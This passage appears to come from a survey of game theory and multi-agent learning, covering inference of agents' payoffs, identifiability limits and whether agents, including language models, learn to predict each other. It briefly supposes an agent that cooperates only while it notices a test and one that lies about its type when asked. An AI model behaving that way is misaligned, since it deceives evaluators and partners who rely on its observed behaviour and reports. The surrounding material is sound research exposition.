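Suppose an agent plays the cooperation game once with each of many partners and cooperates 70% of the time. To begin with, the observer knows that it is an assurance type and wants to find only its precision. If the agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability $p$, cooperating is better than defecting by $3p-2$, so the softmax formula gives

$$\beta\,(3p-2)=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85 .$$

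If the agent is certain that its partners will cooperate, its precision is about 0.85. Its precision is about 1.2 if it expects cooperation with probability 0.9, and about 8.5 if it expects cooperation with probability 0.7. So the agent may be careless and confident that its partners will cooperate, or careful and see little difference between the two actions.

We can narrow these answers to one by assuming that the agents are in equilibrium, so their beliefs about each other are correct. If all the agents are assurance types that cooperate 70% of the time, then $p=0.7$ and the precision is 8.5. But if the agent was in fact certain of cooperation, this estimate of the precision is ten times too high. Equilibrium may also allow more than one pattern of behaviour. A zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, has only one quantal response equilibrium, but the cooperation game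 is not zero-sum. With a precision of 8.5 it has three symmetric equilibria, in which the agents cooperate almost never, 70% of the time or almost always.

If the payoffs are also unknown, more explanations fit the record. An agent that gains 1 from cooperating, whatever its partner does, would also cooperate 70% of the time with a precision of 0.85, regardless of its beliefs. The record also fits an assurance type whose payoffs are all twice as large and whose precision is half as high.

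*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) avoids this last ambiguity by treating the precision as known. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) instead assume that the observer knows the overall size of the payoffs but not their relative sizes. They prove that in a zero-sum game this is enough to recover both the payoffs and the precision, provided that the observed behaviour gives enough independent equations and the agents do not choose all their actions equally often. An agent that did so might be either indifferent or choosing blindly. If the observer is wrong about the overall size, the method still recovers the relative sizes.

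### Payoffs that choices do not reveal

If the observer sees two agents always cooperate with each other, and this is a Nash equilibrium, then each gets at least as much from mutual cooperation as it would from defecting on a cooperator. That rules out exploiting types, but the payoffs for facing a defector could be anything. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows this for the Stag Hunt, a similar game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together. If both always hunt stag, their behaviour is consistent with payoffs that make hunting stag the best choice whatever the other hunter does. An observer who inferred those payoffs would wrongly expect a hunter to keep hunting stag with a partner who had switched to hares.

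An agent that chooses by softmax makes a mistake less often the more it would lose by it, so the frequency of its mistakes narrows down its possible payoffs. In Freihaut and Ramponi's example, two hunters have the same payoffs, and the observer knows their precision and how often each hunts stag. The observer can then calculate how much a hunter gains by hunting stag when the other hunts stag, and by hunting hare when the other hunts hare, but not the four payoffs themselves. In a two-agent game with ten actions per agent, each agent has 100 payoffs, but its behaviour provides only nine independent frequencies.

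Some of the missing information doesn't affect how an agent plays the game. Adding 10 to both of an assurance type's payoffs for facing a cooperator wouldn't change its choices, because cooperating with a cooperator would still earn it 1 more than defecting. But it would change how much the agent would give up to make its partner cooperate. It would also change the utilitarian scores of the outcomes where the partner cooperates, so a principal who wanted to negotiate a fair agreement would need to know about it.

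Freihaut and Ramponi found that payoffs can be recovered, up to a constant, in a zero-sum game if each payoff is the sum of one part that depends on the agent's own action and another that depends on its partner's. The cooperation game does not meet this condition, because an assurance type gains by cooperating with a cooperator but loses by cooperating with a defector.

### Agents of unknown rationality

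All of these methods assume that the agent chooses in a particular way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without that assumption. They call the rule that turns payoffs into a strategy a *planner*. Softmax choice with a given precision is one example, but a planner can include any kind of bias. The observer sees only the behaviour that the planner and payoffs produce together, and for any payoffs, some planner would produce that behaviour. So even an observer who could predict the agent perfectly would not know its payoffs.

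Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour may not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the payoffs, and they show that several absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. One is that the agent wants nothing and its planner ignores payoffs. Another is that the agent is perfectly rational and values each action it takes for its own sake.

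The proof works because every explanation has to reproduce the agent's strategy. A program that contains a sensible explanation can run it to get the strategy, then turn the strategy into an absurd explanation with only a few more lines. It is just as easy to reverse the sign of every payoff and have the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best. In the 70% example, this would be an agent with reversed assurance payoffs and a precision of −0.85.

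The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that sensible explanations of human behaviour are much longer than the absurd ones. For example, a sensible explanation would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

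This may not matter to an observer who only wants to predict. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online post about the paper, compares this to having two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data could distinguish them, and either would do for prediction. But an agent that wants to offer its partner a good deal needs to know which payoffs are real, because a favour would do harm if the real payoffs were the reverse of those it assumed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a related result that whatever a helper does, there are payoffs under which it falls short of the best by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

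People nevertheless often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation, which they call *normative assumptions*. One is that an agent's precision is positive, which rules out the reversed payoffs. The theorem also applies only to behaviour. An observer who could see how an agent reaches its decisions might have other evidence, but agents from different developers seldom have that access to each other.

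### Varying the situation

One way to address these problems is to watch the agent in more than one environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if the agent behaves optimally in each environment, an observer who can design the environments needs only a few to remove all the ambiguity that further observation can remove. For softmax agents, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two sufficiently different environments are typically enough to identify the payoffs up to a constant. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in new environments needs less information, according to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

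These results are about single agents. In a game, the observer also doesn't know what the agent believes about its partner, so it matters which part of the situation the observer varies. The table shows what four explanations of the 70% cooperation rate predict in two new situations. In the first, the platform fines defectors 1. In the second, the agent knows its partner is a program that cooperates 30% of the time.

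| Explanation of the 70% | Precision | Cooperation with a fine of 1 | Cooperation with the 30% program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance type, certain its partner will cooperate | 0.85 | 84% | 28% |
| Assurance type, expects cooperation with probability 0.9 | 1.2 | 89% | 21% |
| Assurance type, expects cooperation with probability 0.7 | 8.5 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| Agent that likes cooperating | 0.85 | 84% | 70% |

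The fine easily distinguishes the third explanation from the others, but not the first from the fourth. The program distinguishes those two because it replaces the agent's own belief with a figure the observer knows. The predictions about the fine also assume that the agent does not expect the fine to make its partner more cooperative, though it probably would.

An agent with reversed payoffs and a precision of −0.85 would match the first row in every column if it also welcomed fines. This is why Armstrong and Mindermann say that observing an agent in more environments does not solve their problem.

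A researcher can run such tests more easily than another agent can. To imitate the program, the other agent would have to defect 70% of the time and convince its partner beforehand that it would. This would reduce its own payoffs and might provoke retaliation. An exploiting type that noticed the test might also cooperate until the test ended.

### Restricting the model

Another reply is to consider fewer explanations. Suppose the observer allows only assurance and exploiting types with positive precision. An exploiting type always expects more from defecting, so it would cooperate less than half the time. An agent that cooperates 70% of the time must therefore be an assurance type that expects cooperation with a probability above 2/3.

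*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) reviews many methods that restrict the possibilities in similar ways. One, designed for games like chess, considers several guesses at how many moves ahead the opponent searches. For each guess, it finds the payoff weights that best fit the opponent's moves, then it keeps the search depth and weights that fit best overall. Like the others, it can go wrong if the real agent is not among the candidates. In the cooperation game, an observer who left out agents that like cooperating would mistake one for an assurance type and wrongly expect it to defect on a partner that usually defects.

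Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences*, combined a restricted model with varied situations. In their negotiation game, players need coloured chips to move across a board towards a goal. A proposer offers to exchange chips with a responder, who can accept, take a rival offer that the proposer cannot see, or refuse both. A proposer who makes a generous offer may care about the responder's score, or may think the responder would refuse anything less.

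The model gives the proposer one set of weights for its own payoffs and another for the payoffs it believes the responder has. Let $U(O)$ be the proposer's payoff from offer $O$, $V(O)$ what it believes the offer is worth to the responder, and $z$ what it believes the rival offer is worth. Refusing both offers is worth 0. The proposer's expected payoff is then

$$U(O)\times\frac{e^{V(O)}}{e^{V(O)}+1+e^{z}},$$

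where the fraction is its estimate of the chance that the responder will accept. The proposer makes a softmax choice among all the offers it could make. The model has no separate precision, so the weights measure payoffs multiplied by precision.

Ficici and Pfeffer proved that no two settings of these weights produce the same behaviour over all possible offers. When an offer is attractive enough, the responder is almost certain to accept it, so the proposer's beliefs hardly matter. The proposer's expected payoff then changes linearly with the offer, and the slope gives the proposer's own weights. For less attractive offers, the expected payoff departs from this line in a way that shows what the proposer believes about the responder. The cooperation game lacks this range of actions, so the observer has to vary the situation instead.

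The proof assumes that the model is right and that offers can be as large as necessary. The data were 536 proposals by 69 people. Ficici and Pfeffer compared several versions of the model by their average error in predicting proposals that were not used to fit them.

| What the model assumes about the proposer | Average error |
|---|---|
| Has its own beliefs about responders, which may be wrong | 4.07 |
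| Different kinds of proposer share the same beliefs | 4.08 |
| Has correct beliefs about responders | 4.09 |
| Does not think about responders | 4.42 |
| Believes responders have the same payoffs as itself | 4.50 |
| Makes offers at random | 5.01 |

The proposers clearly took responders into account, and they did not assume that responders were like themselves. A model in which proposers made this assumption did worse than one in which they had no beliefs about responders. The evidence that the proposers' beliefs were wrong is weak, since the difference between 4.07 and 4.09 had a p-value of 0.07.

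Yet the fitted beliefs looked quite wrong. Real responders fell into two types, about 67% and 33%. In a representative fit, about three quarters of the proposers acted as if the split were nearly even, and the rest as if 97% of responders were of the first type. These different beliefs produced very similar predictions overall, which suggests that 536 proposals were too few to determine the beliefs. The model also left out risk aversion, which Ficici and Pfeffer mention as another possible reason for generous offers.

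### Asking the agent

Asking an agent what it wants would be simpler than inferring its payoffs from its behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this would settle the matter for people, whose accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. In the cooperation game, an exploiting type also has a reason to lie, because it gains by claiming to be an assurance type.

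Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested a more careful way of asking. They gave three open-weight language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) 15 sets of choice tests, many of them developed for people, and compared the results with payoffs inferred from how the same models played three games. In some of the tests, the model divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient.

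In the first game, players contribute to a public good. In the second, they risk a loss if they contribute too little. In the third, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. Each game lasted one to five rounds and came in 500 versions, with different stakes, starting positions and partners. The partner followed a fixed rule, which the prompt disclosed, so the researchers did not have to guess what the model believed about its partner, as with the 30% program.

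They described a model's payoff, apart from a constant factor, as

$$w_m\big[(1-\alpha)X+\alpha Y\big]-w_q\,|X-Y|+w_e E .$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the tokens the model and its partner end up with, and $E$ is a separate environmental benefit. The weight $w_m$ is for money, $\alpha$ is the partner's share of that weight, $w_q$ is for inequality (negative if the model seeks it), and $w_e$ is for the environment. The sizes of $w_m$, $w_q$ and $w_e$ add up to 1, because otherwise their scale could be confused with the softmax precision. Abels and colleagues estimated the payoffs together with softmax errors and any tendency to discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, repeat or avoid the last action, or sometimes choose at random.

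The choice tests were a poor guide to how the three models would play when they had no instructions about what to value. In the tests, all three valued their partner's tokens about as much as their own, but in the games they gave their partner's tokens almost no weight. Payoffs fitted to the tests also underpredicted how much the models earned for themselves, even in the last round, when poor planning could not explain the gap.

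### Are the payoffs stable enough to learn?

Abels and colleagues then instructed the models to adopt various priorities, such as caring only about the environment. The inferred weights matched the instructions fairly well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. The method could distinguish selfish instructions from generous ones but was worse at finer distinctions. When the instructions implied a weight on money of 1/3 or 1/2, the average estimates were 0.47 and 0.48, respectively.

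Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the loss game and 0.88 in the public goods game, but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The models may have cared less about the environment in that game, or their concern for it may have been hard to distinguish from self-interest, because taking less of the resource can also raise a player's own earnings.

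Despite these differences, a model fitted to a language model's choices in one game usually predicted its choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that it followed its instructions perfectly. Payoffs estimated from two different games generally correlated with each other about as closely as either set did with the instructions. This suggests that something fairly stable underlies the models' choices. However, the fitted errors carried over along with the payoffs, and Abels and colleagues say their method does not uniquely separate the two.

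Abels and colleagues collected up to 1,400 episodes for each combination of model, instructions and game, much more data than another agent would have. Even in the cooperation game, it takes about 320 rounds to estimate a 70% cooperation rate to within five percentage points, and four times as many to halve that error. The agent would also not know its partner's instructions, and in this experiment changing the instructions could move most of the weights across nearly their full range. Knowing which language model a partner runs on may therefore reveal little about the partner's payoffs, and a record of how that model acted for one principal may be misleading when it acts for another.

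A partner also wouldn't usually disclose its rule. Abels and colleagues warn that if a model has inaccurate expectations about its partner, the method could mistake those expectations for payoffs, as with the 70% cooperator. The design of their experiment avoided this problem. An agent that expects to keep meeting the same partner in the same game could instead learn to predict the partner's actions directly.

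## Whether agents can learn to predict each other

When an agent tries to predict its partner's actions directly, the partner is also learning and changes its behaviour as it watches the agent. Each is therefore trying to predict something that depends on the other's predictions. Their success depends largely on what each considers possible at the start.

### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that players who repeat a game without end can learn to predict each other. Each player sees every action and knows its own payoffs, but needs no information about anyone else's. It starts with a prior over its opponents' strategies, which need not match the other players' priors, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays the strategy with the highest expected payoff, counting later rounds for less. The main condition is that each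 prior contains a *grain of truth*, which means that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the opponents actually follow. In the long run, the players' predictions then become accurate, and their play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Suppose A, an assurance type, plays the cooperation game with B repeatedly. A gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three strategies: B always cooperates, B always defects, or B tosses a coin every round. None of these reacts to what A does, so A only needs to respond to its prediction for the current round. At first it expects cooperation with probability 1/2. This is below the 2/3 an assurance type needs, so A defects. If B always cooperates, the first round rules out "always defects" and raises A's prediction to 5/6, and A cooperates from then on. After five rounds its prediction is above 98%.

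A cannot stay wrong for long, because its prior probability that B would cooperate in every round was at least 1/3. That probability equals the product of A's predictions for each round, $\tfrac12\times\tfrac56\times\tfrac9{10}\times\cdots$, so the product can never fall below 1/3. A can therefore give B's actual choice a probability of 1/2 or less only once, since two such predictions would bring the product down to 1/4 or lower. If A had given B's strategy a weight of only one in a million, it could make up to 19 such predictions.

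Now suppose B alternates between cooperating and defecting, a strategy that is not on A's list. Two rounds rule out both constant strategies, so A becomes certain that B is tossing a coin. Further evidence cannot add alternation to the list, so A predicts cooperation with probability 1/2 in every later round and always defects. It averages 2.5 per round, but would get 3 if it noticed the pattern.

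If B is also an assurance type with the same prior as A, both defect in the first round. Each then lowers its estimate of the chance of cooperation to 1/6, defects again, and ends up almost certain that the other always defects. B's real strategy, responding to what it learned about A, was not on A's list either. But it led to the same actions as "always defects", and Kalai and Lehrer's condition requires only that the prior allow for the actual course of play. Both agents' predictions are accurate, and mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium.

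The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome. If both agents had started with weights of 0.6 on "always cooperates" and 0.2 on each of the others, each would have expected the other to cooperate with probability 0.7, and both would have cooperated forever. Accurate predictions also don't reveal payoffs. In the version where both always defect, neither agent learns that the other would have preferred mutual cooperation.

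### When learning and optimising conflict

An agent can't make sure of a grain of truth by giving some weight to every strategy its partner might follow, because no prior can learn to predict every strategy. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) explains why. For any method of predicting a partner that has two actions, left and right, some partner will go left whenever the method gives left a probability of 1/2 or less, and right otherwise. The method is then wrong by at least 1/2 in every round. Each agent therefore has to concentrate on some smaller set of strategies.

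Nachbar asks whether a reasonable set of strategies could both be small enough to learn and contain the agents' own best responses. If so, two optimising agents would each choose a strategy the other could learn, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would apply. To avoid assuming that the agents are coordinated, he requires the set to be *neutral*. For example, it must treat the two agents alike, ignore their payoffs, and include trivial variants of its strategies, such as the same strategy with the two actions swapped. Sets defined by a limit on complexity, such as all strategies that remember only the last ten rounds, are neutral.

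He proved that in many games no neutral set can serve both purposes. This holds for sufficiently impatient players whenever neither has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative). In some games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, it holds however patient the players are.

In matching pennies, two agents each show a coin as heads or tails. Agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probability in every round. In Nachbar's example, each agent thinks the other either always shows heads, always shows tails or chooses at random. Each can learn to predict any of these strategies. But the best response to this belief is to watch what the other does and then exploit it, and none of these three strategies does that.

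Suppose agent 1 opens with heads and agent 2 with tails. Agent 1 thinks agent 2 may always show tails, so it switches to tails. Agent 2 thinks agent 1 may always show heads, so it stays with tails. From the second round on, both show tails and agent 2 loses every time. Agent 2 has seen agent 1 show heads once and then only tails, and the only strategy on its list that fits this is random choice. It therefore believes it can't do better by changing, although an observer would see that it could win by switching to heads.

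The general proof uses a similar mismatch. For every strategy that doesn't randomise, there is a partner that would make it do badly in every round. An agent that optimises must therefore be so sure it won't meet this partner that it couldn't learn to predict the partner. But a neutral set always includes such a partner. Adding more complicated strategies doesn't help, because the best response becomes more complicated too. Randomising doesn't help either, since a randomised strategy can be a best response only if the unrandomised strategies it mixes are best responses too. Nachbar later proved a more general version of the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003).

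Nachbar's theorem shows that open-mindedness alone can't guarantee that agents will learn to predict each other. Something else has to coordinate their beliefs before they start to play. Nachbar does not claim that agents must fail without this coordination, or even that they are likely to.

### When the payoffs are unknown

Nachbar's players know each other's payoffs. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves a stronger result for players that know only their own. In its version of matching pennies, the prizes are things like ice cream and milkshakes, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. Foster and Young model this by adding a small random amount to every payoff once, before the first round.

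Suppose the players care only about the current round. If A were sure to show heads, a good predictor would know this and B would show tails. A, also a good predictor, would foresee that and show tails instead. So both can predict well only if at least one of them is choosing at random. A player that always takes the better option chooses at random only if its options are exactly equally good. Let $q$ be the probability that B gives to A showing heads, and let $u_B$ be B's payoff, with A's action written first. B is indifferent only if

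$$q\,u_B(H,H)+(1-q)\,u_B(T,H)=q\,u_B(H,T)+(1-q)\,u_B(T,T).$$

B's prediction $q$ can depend only on its initial beliefs and the actions so far. After ten rounds there are finitely many possible sequences of actions, so $q$ can take only finitely many values. B's payoffs come from a continuous range, so the probability that they satisfy the equation exactly for any of these values is zero.

Foster and Young extended the argument to players who care about the future and so might also cooperate or signal in complicated ways. Their result covers any two-player zero-sum game in which both players randomize over all their actions in every equilibrium. If the uncertainty about payoffs is small enough, then with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles close to a Nash equilibrium. This is true for every learning rule based only on observed actions,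 Bayesian or not, even though the players in the model share a common prior over the payoffs.

The proof depends on players that respond to the tiniest difference in payoffs. Most methods for inferring payoffs assume that agents choose by softmax, so they randomise when their options are nearly equal. This kind of noise can help play converge. In *fictitious play*, each player assumes that its opponent will act with the same frequencies as in the past, and chooses the best response. With random errors added to the choices, play in repeated matching pennies converges to an approximate equilibrium. Foster and Young point out that even without errors, the overall frequencies under fictitious play approach those of the equilibrium. An observer might conclude that the players had learned to play the equilibrium, though neither could predict the other's next move.

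### Programs that can predict each other

Nachbar's difficulty is that a best response tends to fall outside the set of strategies the agents can learn. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle to construct a very large set of strategies that contains its own best responses.

The device deals with two problems that *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes. If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, neither finishes. And no procedure that programs can call will always predict their output correctly, because a program could call it on itself and return the opposite. A reflective oracle answers whether a program will return 1 with a probability above $p$, even if that program uses the oracle. The answer is correct if the probability is above or below $p$, but may be random if the probability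 is exactly $p$. The contrary program queries whether it will return 1 with a probability above 1/2. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program returns 1 half the time, and at that probability the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Matching pennies has the same solution, in which each player picks heads half the time and so leaves the other indifferent between heads and tails.

Suppose an agent's prior covers every environment that a program with access to the oracle could produce. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, shows that a program with access to the oracle can also carry out this agent's best response. The prior therefore gives positive weight to environments that contain other agents of the same kind, so each agent has a grain of truth about the others. This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, who draw payoffs from a continuum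 in which every exact value has probability zero. There are only countably many programs, so a prior can give positive weight to each.

No real agent could use this construction as it stands. Leike and colleagues showed that a reflective oracle can be *limit-computable*, meaning an ordinary program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on each answer, but nobody can tell when it has settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends this to oracles for programs with more than two possible outputs.

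The agents must also use the same oracle. If two assurance types ask it about each other, "both cooperate" and "both defect" are both consistent answers, and the oracle has to give one. Whoever supplies the oracle therefore solves Clifton's equilibrium selection problem before the agents meet.

### Learning only what optimal play produces

In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) argues that Nachbar's condition for learning is stronger than necessary. Nachbar requires each agent to be able to learn any pair of strategies in the set, including ones that no sensible partner would play. Under Norman's condition, agents only need to learn to predict the play that results when both optimise.

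In a game where two agents gain only by choosing different actions, an agent that always chooses heads does badly against a partner that also always chooses heads. Nachbar calls such a partner an "evil twin" and relies on partners like this in the proof, but Norman points out that the partner does just as badly. If both agents were optimising and had learned what the other would do, they would not keep making the same choice. An agent can therefore rule out this course of play without harm. In matching pennies, by contrast, a partner that beats the agent in every round is serving its own interests, so the agent can't safely ignore it.

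Norman compares two numbers for each player to identify the games where this problem remains. One is the player's *minmax* payoff, the lowest expected payoff an opponent can hold it to. The other is the most the player can get by fixing a single action when the opponent plays a best response to it. If there are several best responses, Norman counts the one that is worst for the player. A game belongs to the class *MM\** if the second number is lower than the first for every player. In matching pennies, the minmax payoff is 0, but a player that fixes one action gets −1, so the game is in MM\*. Norman proved that Nachbar's conflict persists in this class if the players are not too patient.

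The cooperation game is not in MM\*. An assurance type has a minmax payoff of 2, because it can always defect. If it fixes on cooperation, another assurance type's best response is to cooperate too, which gives it 4. Two exploiting types each have a minmax payoff of 2 and get exactly 2 by fixing on defection, so their game is also outside MM\*.

Being outside MM\* does not ensure that agents will learn, but Norman gives examples where they can. In one, the agents play a coordination game whose only equilibria without randomising are matching actions, as when two assurance types play each other. Each agent knows that the other remembers at most a certain number of past rounds, and considers all strategies with that much memory equally likely. If the memory is long enough, nearly optimal strategies lead them to choose matching actions in every round from some point on, though the matching action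 could be defection. The agents must know the limit on memory, because without a limit a partner's strategy could keep producing new behaviour for ever.

### Sampling a belief instead of maximising

All these theorems assume that agents maximise expected payoff, exactly or nearly. Language models choose their words partly at random, and Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that it is more realistic to treat the models as sampling from their beliefs. In Kang's model, *posterior-sampling best response*, an agent draws one strategy for its partner at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and then makes the best response as if its partner were certain to use that strategy.

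If an assurance type gives probability 0.6 to "always cooperates" and 0.4 to "always defects", a maximiser would defect in the current round for an expected payoff of 2.6. A sampler would cooperate 60% of the time and expect 2.48. Kang proved that on payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the loss from sampling is at most the probability that two independent draws from the agent's beliefs would differ. That probability is 0.18 when the agent's beliefs are split 0.9 to 0.1 between two strategies and about 0.02 when they are split 0.99 to 0.01, so the loss approaches zero as the agent becomes sure of its partner's strategy.

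Kang's main theorem says that play between such agents eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. For posterior samplers, it assumes that:

- the game repeats without end, everyone sees every action, and the game is not in MM\*;
- each agent considers a finite menu of strategies for its partner, and the menu includes the one its partner really follows;
- as the game goes on, the agent's beliefs concentrate on that strategy, or on others that would make no difference to its own plans;
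- the agent finds an exact best response to the strategy it has drawn, and its later play follows the plan it selected.

The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes or which equilibrium the agents approach. Kang cites evidence that language models learn from a prompt roughly as a Bayesian would, though not always.

In an extension, each agent starts without knowing its own payoffs. After each round, it privately sees a noisy reward and uses it to choose among a finite list of possible payoff tables for itself, which must include the true one. It still represents its partner as one of the strategies on its menu and never estimates the partner's payoffs, so the theorem doesn't show that agents can learn each other's payoffs.

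### Two copies of Qwen

Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, using three decision rules. In direct choice, the model names its next action with its usual reasoning switched off. In predict-then-act, it first predicts its partner's next action and then chooses its own. In posterior sampling, the model picks a label for its partner's strategy from a list, and a separate procedure then simulates several possible replies and selects the one with the highest payoff.

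Two copies of the model using the same rule played one of five games for at least 200 rounds. From round 200 on, the game continued after each round with probability 0.75. Kang ran each combination of game and rule 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200. When any equilibrium action counted as success, all three rules scored 100% in every game, except that direct choice scored 0% in a game between a buyer and a seller. This test is easy to pass, since both mutual defection and mutual cooperation counted as success in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

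Kang then gave the agents a cooperative plan and told each to expect its partner to follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the plan was to cooperate, punish an unprovoked defection for three rounds, and then forgive. When payoffs were known, agents using direct choice or predict-then-act never followed the plan in the scored rounds of any game. The table gives the posterior sampler's results in that case, and the results of all three rules when the agents had to learn their own payoffs.

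| Game | Sampling, payoffs known | Sampling, payoffs unknown | Predict-then-act, payoffs unknown | Direct choice, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes (players want to match but prefer different options) | 100% | 78.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% | 0% |
| Promotions (two firms take turns offering discounts) | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Samaritan (one player helps, the other works or shirks) | 99.5% | 79.1% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
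| Lemons (a seller chooses quality, a buyer decides whether to buy) | 100% | 75.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The failure of predict-then-act fits the theory, because an agent that considers only the next round has no reason to give up an immediate gain to preserve later cooperation. The success of posterior sampling is harder to interpret, because the experiment supplied most of the grain of truth. Both copies had the same menu, and the prompt told each which strategy to expect. Kang therefore describes the result as showing that the model can carry out a plan once it has favourable beliefs. The result does not show whether the model could have discovered an unfamiliar partner's strategy.

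Even in self-play, a fixed menu may not meet the theorem's assumption exactly. Kang correctly points out that an agent that keeps learning still follows a single strategy, because its prior and its rules for updating and acting never change, but the menu then has to include this whole strategy. A short list of fixed rules would not normally include an agent that switches between those rules as it learns. The list may be good enough once both copies have settled on one rule, just as "always defects" was good enough for two assurance types. But if agents came from different developers, one might settle on a rule missing from the other's menu, and its partner could then make the same kind of error as the agent that mistook alternation for a coin toss.

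### When an agent's own choice is evidence

Two copies of a model can also learn about each other from the fact that they are likely to think alike. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that use this similarity. A standard Bayesian agent predicts its environment and treats its own action as a free choice made from outside it. An *embedded* agent has beliefs about a whole universe that includes itself, so it predicts its own actions as well as everyone else's. If it believes its partner works in a similar way, learning what it will do itself gives it evidence about what its partner will do.

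Two exploiting types in the cooperation game face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the partner cooperates with a fixed probability $p$, defecting is better whatever $p$ is. But suppose an agent thinks its partner will match its choice with probability $s$, whichever choice it makes. It then expects $4s$ from cooperating and $2s+5(1-s)=5-3s$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $s>5/7$, or about 0.71. In the *twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, the players are identical copies and $s=1$. Each expects 4 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so both cooperate.

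This way of choosing follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action the agent would most like to learn it had taken. *Causal decision theory* recommends the action with the best effects. Its supporters would say that the agent's choice has no effect on its copy's, and that the agent should defect because defecting gains 1 more than cooperating if the copy cooperates and 2 more if the copy defects. Evidential decision theorists reply that exact copies will never make different choices, so the agent should compare only the outcomes in which they match. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential decision theory is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

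They define a *subjective embedded equilibrium* as one in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about how its behaviour is related to that of others. In an *embedded equilibrium*, each policy is instead a best response given the similarities that actually exist. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth come to play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. To supply the grain of truth, they use reflective oracles and a prior that covers all computable universes and favours simple ones. A universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so this prior gives more weight to similar agents before they have observed anything.

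The predictions differ from those of Nash equilibrium, which is tested by changing one agent's strategy while keeping the others' fixed. An embedded agent that considers a different action also changes its prediction of what similar agents will do. Mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once can therefore be an embedded equilibrium but never a Nash equilibrium. For two identical assurance types, mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium but not an embedded one, since each agent would expect 4 from cooperating and only 2 from defecting. This removes the equilibrium selection problem. If an agent sees no connection between its own choice and its partner's, Nash reasoning applies.

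Earlier theories of cooperation between similar agents often assumed that the agents could read each other's code. Embedded agents need only predict themselves and others jointly and well, and Meulemans and colleagues note that language models already predict their own outputs together with their inputs. But their theorems cover idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and a real agent could misjudge how similar its partner is.

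Experience would correct some of these mistakes. An exploiting type that wrongly expected its partner to match its cooperation would get 0 whenever the partner defected, and would soon change its mind. Other mistakes could last. Suppose the partner always cooperates, and the agent cooperates because it believes that if it defected, the partner would too. It gets 4 in every round, as it predicted. It could get 5 by defecting, but it never tries, so nothing it observes contradicts its belief that they think alike.

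## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

A trained agent can keep a mistaken belief for the same reason as an agent that never tries defecting: its experience never tests it. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts itself so that the actions that earned more become more likely. Most agents trained this way have no explicit prior over their partners. But suppose a fraction $D(m)$ of the partners in training follow strategy $m$, and the agent's own strategy $\pi$ earns $V(\pi,m)$ with them. Training pushes the agent towards the strategy that maximises

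$$\sum_m D(m)\,V(\pi,m).$$

A Bayesian agent with the prior $D$ would maximise the same sum. A well-trained agent therefore acts as if it believed its next partner would come from the training population. An assurance type trained on single rounds of the cooperation game learns to defect if its partners cooperate 60% of the time, and to cooperate if they do so 70% of the time.

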